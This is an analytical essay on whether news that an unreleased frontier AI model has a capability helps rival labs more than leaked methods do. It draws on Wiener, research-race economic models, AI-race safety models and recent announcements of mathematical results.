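# Existence proofs as the main competitive leak from unreleased frontier AI models

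## The claim and where it comes from

A frontier AI model is a model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The companies that train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, often keep a new one to themselves for months. News of what it can do still gets out, because staff talk, the company publishes a test score, or a journalist hears about a demonstration. Rivals then learn that something can be done, although they cannot use the model or read how its makers built it. Such news is called an existence proof because it shows that someone has achieved a capability, without revealing the method. Some people who worry about competition between AI companies think existence proofs are the most useful thing a secretive laboratory gives away. The idea is older than the AI industry, and an early version concerns the atomic bomb.

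### From training run to release

A frontier model begins as a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips adjust those values for weeks or months until the network is good at predicting the next fragment of text in an enormous collection. The company then trains it further by reinforcing correct answers, working code and similar outputs. The result is a file called the weights, which holds the final values. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. The method is a separate asset, made up of the code, the data, the training recipe and the engineers' memory of what failed.

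An unreleased model is one the public cannot use, though employees, testers or selected partners may. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company before release, while it tests them for dangerous abilities, measures what they can do and refines them. The company's own staff also use them during this time. Release usually means that customers can query a model on the company's servers, while the company keeps the weights. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, an essay about companies' internal models, Delaney and Acharya (2025) write that the cost of a frontier training run was approaching $1 billion by August 2025.

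Companies sometimes withhold expensive models because testing reveals serious risks, and they can also have commercial reasons. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some model work in August of that year after finding that Astra, then an upcoming model, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. On the commercial side, Delaney and Acharya point out that a model good enough to do the work of software engineers and researchers speeds up the company that owns it, and selling access would give competitors the same help. They expect the incentive to withhold models to grow as the models improve, to the point where a company may never release some important systems.

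A company may also hold a model back because it fears how rivals will respond. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company had an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and kept it back because it worried that a release would start an arms race. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* quotes him calling the decision "very commercially expensive". Outsiders do not always accept such explanations. When Anthropic published claims about its Mythos model without releasing it to the public, *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised some of the commentary for replacing analysis with hype. A company's praise for a model that nobody else can try is weaker evidence than a bomb going off, because rivals can be just as sceptical.

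### Existence proofs, hints and method leaks

A newspaper chess problem illustrates the difference between an existence proof, a hint and a method leak. The caption "White to play and mate in three" is an existence proof. It gives no move, but because the reader knows a solution exists, she keeps going after the obvious lines fail and takes seriously a queen sacrifice that she would have dismissed in a real game. If a friend then mentions that the solution starts with a sacrifice, she has a hint, which narrows the search without giving the answer. The printed solution on the back page is a method leak.

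A method leak is the escape of an AI model's algorithm, data, training recipe, code or weights. A hint might be the family of techniques behind a result, or the rough size of the training run. Delaney and Acharya recount that in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how its researchers design models. That was at least a hint, and it may have been a method leak, depending on how much detail the messages held. A cleaner existence proof came in 2025, when OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition but would not release it for months. Rivals knew how well the model had performed but could not query it.

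Even that case was not a pure example, because announcing a result tends to hint at how it was achieved. If a company known for training large language models announces a maths result, its rivals will have a fair idea of where to start looking.

### Wiener on the atomic bomb

The argument that the mere fact of success is very valuable appears in "Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy", a chapter of Norbert Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*. Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, was writing in the early 1950s against his country's habit of classifying anything with a military use. He held that stored knowledge quickly loses its value and that a country is safe only while it keeps learning, whereas he thought the public imagined that a nation could store scientific know-how the way it stores rifles.

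Secrecy gets in the way of learning. His example was an integral equation that arose in three unrelated military projects during his own war work. Because the projects could not share results, the equation in effect had to be solved three separate times, which delayed the work by six months to a year and probably a good deal more. An enemy who learned the result would have had to make considerable use of it to do as much harm.

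He then compared science to codebreaking. In his account, a scientist deciphers nature, and a law of nature is about the worst thing to try to keep secret. A spy can go after the people and papers that carry a secret, but a physicist can study the atomic nucleus directly. The most important thing for a codebreaker to know is that a message is not gibberish, so people who want to frustrate codebreakers mix meaningless strings in with real messages. A codebreaker who cannot tell them apart will spend weeks on the meaningless strings and may give up on a real message that could be solved.

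Atomic explosives were the same sort of problem. Wiener wrote that the largest item of information the United States could publish about them was that they exist. Once a scientist knows that a problem has an answer, his whole attitude to it changes, and he is "already some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer". Wiener concluded that the possibility of building a bomb was the one secret America might have kept, and that it had given this secret to every potential enemy without a second thought. He expected others to build a bomb in "merely a few years", more or less anywhere, because able scientists and laboratories were so widely distributed.

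Wiener's fifty per cent is a figure of speech. He did not specify whether he meant years, money or ideas, and he cited no measurement of it. It is also less extreme than it sounds. If the news takes a rival halfway, it could be the largest single factor and still contribute no more than everything else combined, including documents, spies and the rival's own labour.

His forecast of a few years also depends on the remark about scientists and laboratories, since a country with neither would gain very little from knowing that the bomb worked. The Soviet programme is the obvious test of the forecast, but it had information from spies as well as the news that the bomb worked.

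In AI, the counterpart of the laboratory is a very large number of chips and the money to run them. Delaney and Acharya note that American export controls aim to keep this hardware from adversaries, and conclude that stealing a finished model could be far more attractive to China or Russia than building one from scratch. A rival that is short of chips does not get them from another proof that such a model is possible. Wiener's condition fits much better when the rival is another well-funded American laboratory with a comparable staff and its own data centres.

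### The argument comes to AI

In March 2023 Anthropic published *Core Views on AI Safety*, which defended training frontier models partly by arguing that safety research needs them. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a member of the company's technical staff, posted it on LessWrong, a forum where people argue about AI risk, under the title *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*. The comments soon turned to whether the company was speeding up a race that it claimed to fear.

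One commenter thought Anthropic deserved credit for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT, when doing so would probably have brought in a lot of investment. Another doubted that the restraint had achieved much, because word of Claude's abilities had, as this commenter understood it, reached OpenAI employees anyway. This person's best guess was that OpenAI developed ChatGPT in substantial part because someone had seen or heard about an impressive Claude demo. The commenter put only about 30% on the guess and offered no evidence for it, so it shows what mechanism people had in mind and little more. The reply was that both things could be true: OpenAI may have felt pressure from Anthropic, and Anthropic had still held back. It came with a ranking of five acts, from the one that speeds up AI development least to the one that speeds it up most:

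1. building nothing
2. building something and keeping it completely secret
3. building something that competitors learn about
4. building something and generating public hype with demos
5. building something, generating hype and releasing it to users and customers

Existence proofs separate the second act from the third and fourth. The third informs a few rival engineers, while the fourth also reaches investors, governments and the rivals' own executives, who decide where the money goes. This ordering seems right, but it leaves out how much more each act helps competitors than the one before, which a company would need to know to decide whether to hold a model back. Holding it back accomplishes little if competitors who only hear about the model speed up nearly as much as they would if it went on sale.

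The same reply leaned towards the second possibility, on the grounds that Anthropic had not released Claude and so the huge wave of hype would not have come, at least for a while, without the public release of ChatGPT. Amodei later gave a similar account, describing the decision as a one-time step that delayed an escalation in competition for some time. According to Tech Newsday, he added that Anthropic waited to release and then "someone else did". Both accounts come from interested or sympathetic parties, and neither shows what OpenAI would have done if it had never heard of Claude.

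Further down the same thread, a commenter makes the strong version of the claim. The commenter thought that training cutting-edge models without releasing them would be a pretty good move if not for the enormous hype about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Given that hype, the commenter expected word of the models to get out anyway, and thought that usually "the fact that something is possible is most of the secret". This is close to Wiener's position but a little bolder, since "most" means more than half.

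The commenter then began to retract the claim, saying it might be true of transformers, the network design behind today's language models, but false of other problems. Perhaps leaks hardly mattered, because with so much hype people would attempt the same things whether or not they heard about a success. And when a laboratory succeeds through a clever trick, as sometimes happens, others can't learn the method from evidence of its model's performance, though that evidence might set hundreds of smart people looking for it. The commenter decided that the question for any particular result is how much information has to leak before someone else can replicate it.

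These doubts leave a fairly narrow claim. When there is an obvious way to do a task, news that it has been done is nearly all a rival needs, but competitors may already be pursuing that method, in which case the news only confirms an assumption they were acting on. When the result took a trick, the news is a real surprise but leaves most of the work undone. An existence proof should therefore help rivals most when the method was available to everyone and few people believed it would work. How often AI research has met those conditions is a historical question, and the answer may well have changed since 2023, as more companies came to assume that larger training runs would be worthwhile.

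### Three claims

People who repeat the argument tend to run three claims together.

The modest version of the claim is that existence proofs speed rivals up at all. Testing it requires comparing two lengths of time. The follow time runs from the first public showing of a capability to the first rival system that matches it. The counterfactual follow time is how long the rival would have taken if it had never heard of the first success. The effect of the existence proof alone is the difference between the two, but only the follow time can be observed. A rival that matches a new model within four months may have learned a great deal from the announcement, or it may have been four months from finishing anyway.

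A stronger claim is that existence proofs matter more than the other ways knowledge gets out, such as theft, published papers, employees who change jobs, and distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation requires access to the outputs, so it mostly threatens released models. Someone could accept that news of a success saves rivals three months and still reject the stronger claim if a copied training recipe saves them two years. But news reaches all rivals at once with no effort on their part, whereas a stolen recipe helps whoever stole it, so a small gain for each rival could still add up to a larger effect on the field.

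The last claim is about what it means to "advance the frontier". People usually say that a company does this when it releases something better than anything on the market. But if much of what helps rivals is learning that a capability is feasible, a company that trains the best model in the world and lets this be known has already helped them, and declining to sell the model undoes little of that. Release also brings revenue, excited investors and outputs to distil, so existence proofs could be the biggest leak from an unreleased model and still matter much less than releasing it would. Secrecy could also fail for an unrelated reason. If departing staff take the recipe to a competitor, holding the model back will not slow that competitor much, whatever it had already heard.

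## How news of a success changes a rival's research

How much a rival gains from an existence proof depends on what it would have done without one. The proof might lead a company that had dismissed the idea to start work on it, but might change nothing for a company already working on it as hard as it can. Economists call this kind of competition a research race, and a very simple version of their models is enough to distinguish the two cases.

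### Giving up on something possible

Suppose a company is considering a research project whose goal may be impossible. Let p be the probability it assigns to the goal being achievable by a route it could pursue. If the goal is achievable, the team succeeds at a rate of λ a year, and otherwise it never succeeds. The work costs c a year. Success pays V and ends the project.

A company spends c a year on a project. Its expected return is pλV a year, where p is its current estimate of the probability that the goal is achievable, λ is the yearly success rate if it is, and V is the value of success. The company keeps working while pλV is greater than c, which is the same as p being above c/(λV). Suppose c is $2 billion a year, V is $10 billion and λ is 0.5 a year. An achievable project then takes two years on average, though the team could succeed in a month or still have nothing after five years.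 The cutoff for p is 0.4, and a company that puts the probability lower than that will not pay for the work.

Every month without success is a reason to lower p. A team working on an achievable goal still has nothing after t years with probability e^(−λt), which here is 61% after one year. A team working on an impossible goal is certain to have nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the belief after t years of failure:

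p·e^(−λt) / (p·e^(−λt) + 1 − p)

A sceptical company that starts at 0.5 reaches the cutoff and quits after about 0.8 years, while one that starts at 0.9 would go on for about 5.2 years.

| Starting belief (p) | Time before it quits | Chance of success by then, if the goal is achievable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | never starts | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 years | 33% |
| 0.7 | 2.5 years | 71% |
| 0.9 | 5.2 years | 93% |

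So the company that starts at 0.5 abandons an achievable goal two times in three. Its reasoning is sound, because given what it knew, the project was no longer worth the money.

*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) analyses this kind of learning with several players. ("Bandit" is slang for a slot machine.) Each player divides her effort between a safe option with a known return and a risky one, which either produces successes at random moments or never produces any. The risky option is good for everyone or bad for everyone, and all the players see each other's results. Their belief that it is good falls as described above, at a speed that depends on their combined effort on it, and jumps to 1 when anyone succeeds. The paper's examples are health authorities testing a new drug and oil companies drilling at an unexplored site. As in the single-company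 case, players sometimes give up on a risky option that is good.

A rival's lack of success also discourages research. If two companies each start out believing there is a 0.5 probability that a result is achievable, and each can see that the other has found nothing, they learn from both failures and quit after about five months instead of ten. Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic Research-and-Development Competition with Learning*, studied firms that do not know how easy an innovation is. They found that firms cut research spending as time passes without success, and may leave the race. With more competitors, each firm tends to work harder at any given level of belief, but beliefs also change at a different speed, so Malueg and Tsutsui could not say in general whether more competitors lead to more research at each point in time.

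In the model of Keller and colleagues, players also do too little risky work because they would rather learn from someone else's. In the equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, a group gives up on the risky work at the same level of doubt as a single player would. A company that expects a competitor to find out whether something is possible therefore has a reason to wait, so the prospect of an existence proof can slow rivals down before the proof arrives. The model probably overstates this effect for AI companies, because its players lose nothing by coming second and see every result immediately, whereas AI companies compete for customers and hide most of their failures.

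### What the news changes

Now suppose another company shows that the capability exists. If the sceptic believes the news and could follow the same route, its p rises to 1. Expected returns are now 5 a year against costs of 2, so it restarts the project, which it expects to take two years.

The news changes much less for the company that started at 0.9. It was already working on the goal, which would have taken another two years on average if achievable. Unless the company raises its budget, it still needs two years on average after the announcement. The news only removes the 7% chance that it would eventually have given up on something achievable.

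Both companies match the leader about two years after the announcement on average, so an outside observer could not tell them apart by their follow times, even though the sceptic would probably never have matched the leader without the news. Measured imitation times have the same limitation. Wiener's "fifty per cent" also can't be a constant, because the same news helps some companies enormously and others hardly at all.

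News of a success also changes rivals' research budgets, and the model in Hussain's *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties* suggests that companies that doubted the goal was achievable will increase theirs the most. In the model, firms choose how hard to work as well as whether to work. A firm's research effort at any moment equals the effort it would make if it were certain the goal was achievable, multiplied by its current belief that it is. A company whose belief rises from 0.5 to 1 therefore doubles its effort, while one that goes from 0.9 to 1 adds about a ninth. Costs rise with the square of effort, so the first company would spend four times as much as before. Hussain's race ends when any firm wins, so applying this rule to a follower extends the model.

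A method leak raises λ, so a company that copies the recipe succeeds sooner. If a leaked training recipe raises λ from 0.5 to 2, the average time to success falls from two years to six months, for sceptics and believers alike. The cutoff also falls, from 0.4 to 0.1, because a company that could find out quickly whether something works will try it even if it has serious doubts. An existence proof instead changes p, and through p the company's effort. A recipe that comes with good evidence that it worked changes both p and λ.

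The jump to p = 1 is a simplification because the leader's route may not be open to the rival, for instance if the leader used far more chips than the rival can buy. Suppose that after the announcement a company is sure the capability exists but only 70% sure that it could reach it with its own resources. It restarts its research but quits again after two and a half years if nothing works.

The news may also be wrong. Hussain recounts the case of cold fusion. In 1989, Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann of the University of Utah announced that they had apparently produced energy from nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had only one unverified experiment, but they rushed because they were competing with a rival team. Laboratories spent time and money trying to reproduce the result, most attempts failed, and research tapered off. AI companies also have reasons to announce early, although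 a false claim about a language model is harder to sustain once customers can use it.

Rivals can also raise p without any announcement. In Dong's two-player version of the model by Keller and colleagues, one player knows more than the other at the start. When the better-informed player keeps working hard, the uninformed player takes that as good news and carries on too. In AI, a competitor that sees a well-informed company spend heavily on an approach could draw the same conclusion, even if the company has shown nobody a result.

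### Looking for the right route

The simple model assumes that λ is constant, which implies that a team with five years of work behind it is no closer to success than a team that has just started. Economists call this property memorylessness. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, objects that it makes a firm's past research irrelevant to its behavior, and builds a model in which knowledge accumulates. In that model, the firm that is behind works to catch up under some conditions.

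Research can also be seen as a search through a list. In *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, Akcigit and Liu (2013) describe innovation as trial and error, in which some paths lead to the goal and others do not. Suppose there are ten possible routes to a capability, each equally likely to be the one that works, and a team needs six months to try each. Trying them in turn, the team will take 33 months on average to find the right one. A hint that rules out five wrong routes cuts the average to 18 months, and a recipe that identifies the right route cuts the time to 6.

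Knowing only that one of the ten works leaves the expected time at 33 months, but it changes how the team reacts to failure. Suppose the team started out thinking there was an even chance that one of the ten would work, and has now tried nine without success. It should put the chance of the tenth working at about 9%, and may well not try it. If it then learns that a competitor succeeded with one of the ten, the tenth is certain to work. Here the existence proof helps most when the team has already done most of the search, because the failures have narrowed down which one works.

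Unless a team knows that a competitor's route was on its own list of candidates, the competitor's success doesn't show that anything on the list will work. If the competitor used a clever trick that nobody else had thought of, the team will finish its list and find nothing. The existence proof can then delay the team by leading it to keep looking in the wrong place.

Most rivals would test several routes at once if they had enough people and chips. Suppose there are ten equally likely routes, only one works, and each takes six months to test. A company that can test all ten at once finishes in six months with or without the recipe, which saves it only the money it would have spent on the other nine. A company with five teams needs nine months on average, and a hint that narrows the search to five routes cuts that to six. Hints and recipes therefore save the most time for rivals who are short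 of people and chips. In AI, the number of chips probably determines how many large experiments a company can run at once. Real routes are also not equally likely to work, and researchers try the most promising ones first.

A list of dead ends also shortens the search in this example. An engineer who changes jobs and says only "we tried these five and they went nowhere" helps the new employer as much as one who names the five that remain, provided the old team tested the ideas properly. Either disclosure cuts the longest possible search from 60 months to 30. But an idea that fails at one scale may work at a larger one, so a list of failures can mislead.

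### When the news puts a rival off

So far the example has assumed that the company earns 10 whether or not it is first. Being second may pay much less, because the leader has already signed up the customers or hired the best staff. Suppose second place pays 3. Even if the news fully convinces the sceptic (p = 1), the expected return is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 a year, less than the 2 that the work costs, so the sceptic stays out.

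The believer should quit as well. Before the announcement, it was competing for a prize of 10 and would have continued for up to five years, but now it knows that prize is gone. In this example, the existence proof slows the field down, and it would encourage a company only if second place were worth more than 4. A method leak would still bring both companies back, because with λ = 2 the return is 6 a year.

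*Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) models how one firm's success can both discourage and encourage its rival. Firms in the model don't know how hard the project is. When one completes an intermediate stage, its rival has less chance of winning but also learns that the project may be easier than it feared. Choi describes the encouraging effect as "If you can do that, why not me?" Models that assumed the project was feasible left out this effect, and some of them predicted that a follower would drop out as soon as the leader got slightly ahead.

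Hussain describes Choi's result as the opposite of that prediction, with the follower speeding up. Choi is more cautious, saying that the outcome depends on which effect is larger. Choi also suggests that the model could explain why firms sometimes shelve innovations. A firm that expects its success to encourage competitors has a reason to keep quiet about it.

In Choi's model, the success is an intermediate step, and no one has yet won the main prize. This fits AI if today's models are steps towards something far more valuable, but it fits less well when the announcement concerns a finished product.

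Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, in *Designing Dynamic Contests*, worked out when each effect wins. Two competitors race through two stages. Stage A may be impossible, but if it can be done then stage B can be done too, at a success rate of μ a year. Once someone completes stage A and the organiser announces it, nobody doubts any longer that the goal is achievable. The leader continues if the final prize is at least c/μ. The laggard still has to complete stage A and then beat the leader through stage B, so it needs a bigger prize to continue:

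(c/μ) × (1 + (2μ + r)/λ)

Here r is the rate at which the competitors discount future money. With λ = 0.5 and c = 2 as before, μ = 0.25 and no discounting, the leader carries on for any prize of 8 or more and the laggard only for 16 or more. If the prize is 10, the existence proof makes the laggard quit. If the prize is 20, the laggard keeps going, though it may well have been about to give up on stage A before the news.

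Bimpikis and colleagues also compared contests that announce progress with contests that hide it. If the organiser would announce any progress at once, competitors take silence as bad news and soon lose heart. If the organiser hides progress, they learn less from silence and keep trying for longer. Hiding progress makes it more likely that someone eventually finishes, provided the expected prize money is the same and the final prize is large enough to keep a laggard competing when progress is public. But when someone does finish, they finish sooner on average if progress was public, because nobody drops out of stage A after a competitor has completed it. An organiser can often do better than either by staying quiet until a set date and then announcing whether anyone has made progress.

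Something like the first half of this applies to AI. If companies are known to sit on finished models for months, a rival that hears nothing learns little about whether its competitors have failed. The contest is otherwise a poor match for AI, because nobody in the field controls both the prizes and the announcements and there are more than two serious competitors. Stage B is also not guaranteed to work, whether it means making the model cheap enough to sell or reaching the next level of capability.

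Whether a success discourages AI rivals depends on how much they would gain from coming second. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) models a firm that acts after seeing what another has done. It finds that competition can either encourage the follower or pre-empt it, depending on how competition affects the additional value of the innovation. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2015) finds that when the whole prize goes to the first to succeed, an organiser who wants to maximise the chance of innovation does best to announce successes immediately. Changing both how the prize is shared and what gets announced can produce more innovation.

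Second place in AI currently looks fairly good, because several companies sell similar models and one that matches the leader a few months late still has customers. That favours the encouraging effect. This could change if the leader's model began doing much of the work of building its successor, because a lead of a few months might then be impossible to close. A rival who believed that would either stop or take bigger risks, and the simple model does not include bigger risks.

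### Rivals who learn that they are close

Some models of AI races include risk-taking, though most of them leave out p. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that each have some ability to build AI and choose how many safety precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, the fastest team always wins, and if the winner took too few there may be a disaster. The paper compares teams that know nobody's ability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Teams are safest in the first case. With two teams, the strongest possible dislike of losing and abilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.5, the paper's formulas give a 25% chance of disaster in the first case, 50% in the second and 52% in the third.

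A team may not know its own ability because, as Armstrong and colleagues explain in a footnote, AI researchers know what resources they have but not how hard AI is or which routes are likely to lead there. An existence proof removes some of that ignorance, so under this model it should make a race more dangerous. However, the model is a limited guide to AI. In the model, someone always wins, no team gives up because the goal looks impossible, and the best team never has bad luck.

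*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. The stronger state is more likely, but not certain, to win, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. When the states can see each other's abilities, they compete less if they are far apart and cut safety drastically to get ahead if they are close. In the model, openness is riskier than secrecy only when decisiveness is high. In one example, openness becomes riskier once a lead of 0.1, on an ability scale from 0 to 1.44, gives about a 65% chance of winning.

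They illustrate the close race with Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. The United States already had a satellite programme, but it had underestimated Soviet progress and President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority. After the launch he did, and the first American satellite went up in January 1958. Officials in Washington already knew that satellites were possible, so p hardly moved. The Americans acted because being behind had become embarrassing and frightening, which in the simple model means a higher V. Most of the work must have been done before Sputnik, because four months is too short to build a satellite programme from nothing.

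South Africa has been cited as an example of successful secrecy because it assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals. But everyone had known since 1945 that nuclear weapons were possible, so South Africa hid only that it had them. The case is evidence that secrecy can avoid provoking a rival, but it is little evidence of the value of hiding that a technology is possible.

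Emery-Xu and colleagues say that states hide their capabilities partly because "even proof-of-concept demonstrations could lead to increased competition", citing Bimpikis and colleagues. In Bimpikis and colleagues' model, however, a demonstration can also make the laggard drop out.

People who feel they are losing seem to take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants played rival companies over an average of ten rounds, choosing between safe and unsafe development. Falling behind made participants more likely to choose unsafe development. Real companies can also drop out, but participants were only given the choice between safe and unsafe development, so the experiment can't show how often people who are behind would rather stop.

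*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states deciding whether to race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. When both are confident that it can be built and neither considers catastrophe bad enough to hold back, the leading state becomes self-confident, the trailing one becomes desperate, and they race. Moderate uncertainty about whether it can be built widens the range of conditions under which a pause is rational for both, as does a smaller advantage for the winner. In this model, a convincing demonstration could do harm even if no rival learned anything about the method, because it would remove the doubt that made pausing attractive. The model can't establish how much doubt the governments concerned actually have.

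Keeping capabilities secret makes it harder for companies to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms that agree to pace their development. Unlike simpler models, it assumes that a competitor sees a firm's internal progress only after a lag. The longer the lag, the bigger the lead a firm can build before the competitor responds, and the more tempting it is to break the agreement. If news of an internal model gets out early, the effective lag is shorter than the company planned, so the leak that helps a rival catch up would also make it harder to cheat.

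## What outsiders can learn about a model they cannot use

Rivals rarely receive an existence proof alone. They hear a rumour, see a test score or read a list of solved problems, often with some detail about cost or technique. Such news can raise a rival's estimate of the probability that the goal is achievable (p), narrow its search for a method, or change how much it spends. The table lists types of news roughly from least to most informative.

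| What gets out | Belief that it is achievable | Search for a route | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumour that something works | Rises a little, depending on the source | No change | Can jump if trying is cheap |
| Score on a named benchmark | Rises for that kind of task | Gives a target to measure against | Rises if the rival sees a gap |
| Demonstration or published output | Rises a lot | Shows which problems to try | Rises, among investors too |
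| Cost and compute | Shows whether the rival can afford it | Rules out some routes | Lets the rival set a budget |
| Family of techniques | Rises a little more | Narrows the list sharply | Moves staff to that family |
| Scaling chart | Rises for the next step as well | Shows what to increase | Lets the rival price further gains |

The order is only a rule of thumb, since a detailed rumour from a trusted engineer can be more useful than a vague remark about technique.

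### From a rumour to a hint

A rumour can prompt a large project. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI heard that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical questions that each carried a $1 million prize. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison (2026), *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the rumours and a "step change" in the performance of an unreleased internal model led it to try every Millennium problem still open. About 88 hours after it started the first agents (copies of the model working on their own), it had an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid motion. The effort used roughly 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*.

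The rumour was exaggerated. OpenAI eventually traced it to Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee who was working with him in his spare time. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* explains that they had solved three problems closely related to Navier–Stokes but not the problem itself. A partly false existence proof therefore led OpenAI to produce a real one. OpenAI can't have learned much from the rumour about what its own model could do. The rumour probably just made a few million dollars seem worth spending that week, and OpenAI might have made the same attempt a month later without it.

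Buckmaster doubts that only a rumour reached OpenAI. He says its solution took a broad approach that "almost nobody" else was working on, and he asked whether the model had trained on drafts he and Alpöge had put into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI denies accessing their data, and the rumour-only account suits it. If OpenAI did learn their approach, it had a hint or a method leak as well as the rumour.

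A benchmark score is more specific than a rumour. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems from mathematicians' own unpublished work. OpenAI's chief scientist said the model had probably solved at least five, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. A competitor could run its own models on the same problems to see how far behind it was, but it would still not know how to catch up.

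Outsiders can inspect a demonstration, but the developer usually chooses what to show. A single impressive proof might be the best of a thousand attempts, whereas a score of five out of ten includes the failures.

Cost and compute figures can turn an existence proof into a hint. In the earlier example of a team with ten possible routes, a hint is news that lets the team cross one off. Before OpenAI released Astra, it published ten mathematical results from an internal version of that model. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding all ten solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at the price customers paid for Sol, an existing OpenAI model. A competitor who believes that figure can rule out an enormous search as the source of the results, and should look for a better model. The Navier–Stokes figures don't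 rule out such a search.

A developer gives rivals a hint when it names the family of techniques behind a result. After OpenAI's gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, members of the team described their methods in an interview, summarised in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. They said they had used general-purpose methods: reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, and more computation while the model works on a problem. They also said three researchers had done the final two months of work, building on the company's wider infrastructure. A rival choosing between this approach and a specialised theorem-proving system could now favour the general one. It might also underestimate the work required if it overlooked the infrastructure the three researchers relied on.

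Google and OpenAI both reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that Google's approach was a bit different from his company's. A third company can learn more from two successes by different routes than from one. If it tries ten equally promising routes in turn, at six months each, it will take 22 months on average to find one that works if two of them do, compared with 33 months if only one does.

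A scaling chart plots a model's performance against the computation that went into it. If the line rises steadily, a rival learns that the method works, which quantity to increase, and roughly how much the next improvement will cost. An executive can use this to request a budget. The chart is less useful if the developer leaves the numbers off the axes, and the trend may not continue beyond the last point.

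### Bostrom's information hazards

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) classifies the ways true information can lead to harm, partly by how the information travels. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a weapon blueprint, and corresponds to a method leak. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. Under idea hazards, Bostrom mentions that the "mere demonstration" that something like a nuclear bomb is possible can make it more likely that someone else will succeed in building one.

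Existence proofs are an imperfect fit for Nick Bostrom's category of idea hazards, because his other examples are closer to hints. One is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which gives a physicist a place to start. An existence proof may contain no such idea. In AI, rivals often have the idea already and doubt only whether it will work.

An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a promising possibility that is already known. An adversary has many options to consider, so pointing to a few of them saves it a lot of searching. The Navier–Stokes rumour fits this description well, since OpenAI already knew about the Millennium problems and had the model. But a genuine existence proof also reveals a new fact, which an attention hazard need not do.

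An existence proof tends to come with two other hazards. A template hazard arises when others can copy an example, such as a competitor's processes or the way it organises its staff. The three-person olympiad team is a possible template. A signalling hazard arises when an action reveals something about whoever took it. A company that demonstrates a model reveals that it may be ahead. This can attract investors, or alarm competitors who already believed the capability was achievable, as Sputnik alarmed Washington.

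Bostrom also classifies hazards by their effects. For the leading company, an existence proof is what he calls a competitiveness hazard, a risk that a competitor will become stronger by gaining information. But the same news can benefit the leader if it makes a trailing company give up. His typology covers only true information, so it leaves out bluffs and the mistaken part of the Navier–Stokes rumour, although a rival that believes a false claim may behave as it would if the claim were true.

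### How the news gets out

Outsiders learn about an unreleased model most obviously from announcements, and companies can control how much these contain. In September 2026, OpenAI said its internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems but did not name them, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Competitors learned that the model was strong at mathematics, but not which problems to try on their own models.

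A system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and safety tests, is usually more informative because it contains scores. Developers usually publish the card when they release the model, but they can also publish one for a model they are withholding, which gives competitors scores to aim for before they can try the model.

Outside evaluators and early customers also learn about models before the public does. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview while withholding it from everyone else. Confidentiality agreements may limit what evaluators and customers say, but companies don't always ask for them. When OpenAI invited computer scientists to examine a result from its internal model in October 2026, one of them, Ryan Williams, said they had not signed one, according to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu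 z roku 1999*.

Staff talk is harder to control, especially when employees belong to a small academic community. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that mathematicians heard a large OpenAI release was coming in October and rushed to publish their own AI-assisted work before it could overtake them. Companies can also reveal unreleased models by accident, for example by leaving a draft announcement on a public server. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* describes how the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, revealed that OpenAI had an unreleased model more capable than the one it was selling.

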